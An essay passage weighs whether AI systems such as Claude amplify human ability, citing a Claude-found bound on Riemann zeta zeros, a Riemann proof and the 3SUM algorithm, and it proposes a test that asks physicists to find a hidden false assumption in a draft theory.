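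An Anthropic result from August is similar. A staff member asked Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. It couldn't, but along the way it found a new bound on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* contains the transcript of the copy of Claude that found the bound, which worked for about three and a half hours. Its instructions came from another copy of Claude, not from a person. The approach in those instructions failed, and it got the result by turning the same idea around in a way the instructions hadn't suggested. Two of the company's mathematicians then examined the work to understand it. Anthropic describes the result as extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas. That is fair to the earlier mathematicians whose work Claude used, but it doesn't mean that anyone at the company became better at mathematics.

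The Riemann proof is harder to classify. Alpöge chose the direction, and by his account the choice mattered. But he is the only human witness, and nobody can repeat the work as a fair test, because any later model may have been exposed to the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute must address a version of this question before it can award its prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, says the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

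The 3SUM paper comes closest to showing that AI can amplify people's abilities. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had worked on the problem without Claude and failed, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. Claude found the algorithm before they saw it, so that part is evidence about Claude's abilities. But they then strengthened the algorithm and drew further consequences from it. Claude's result helped the two experts achieve more than they had without it, though nobody knows how much of their later work Claude could have done alone.

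None of these cases shows a person choosing better concepts with an AI's help, which is what an amplified Einstein would do. Experimenters could test for that more directly than the Einstein test does. They would give physicists a draft theory with a hidden false assumption, like the Entwurf theory, and time how long they take to find it with and without an AI. The theory would have to be obscure enough that the physicists hadn't read about the mistake and the model hadn't been trained on descriptions of it.

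Einstein's case suggests such a test should also record whether people accept a correct objection. Besso may have warned him in 1913 that his equations failed the rotation check, in which case the same objection from a machine would have saved him time only if he had believed it.
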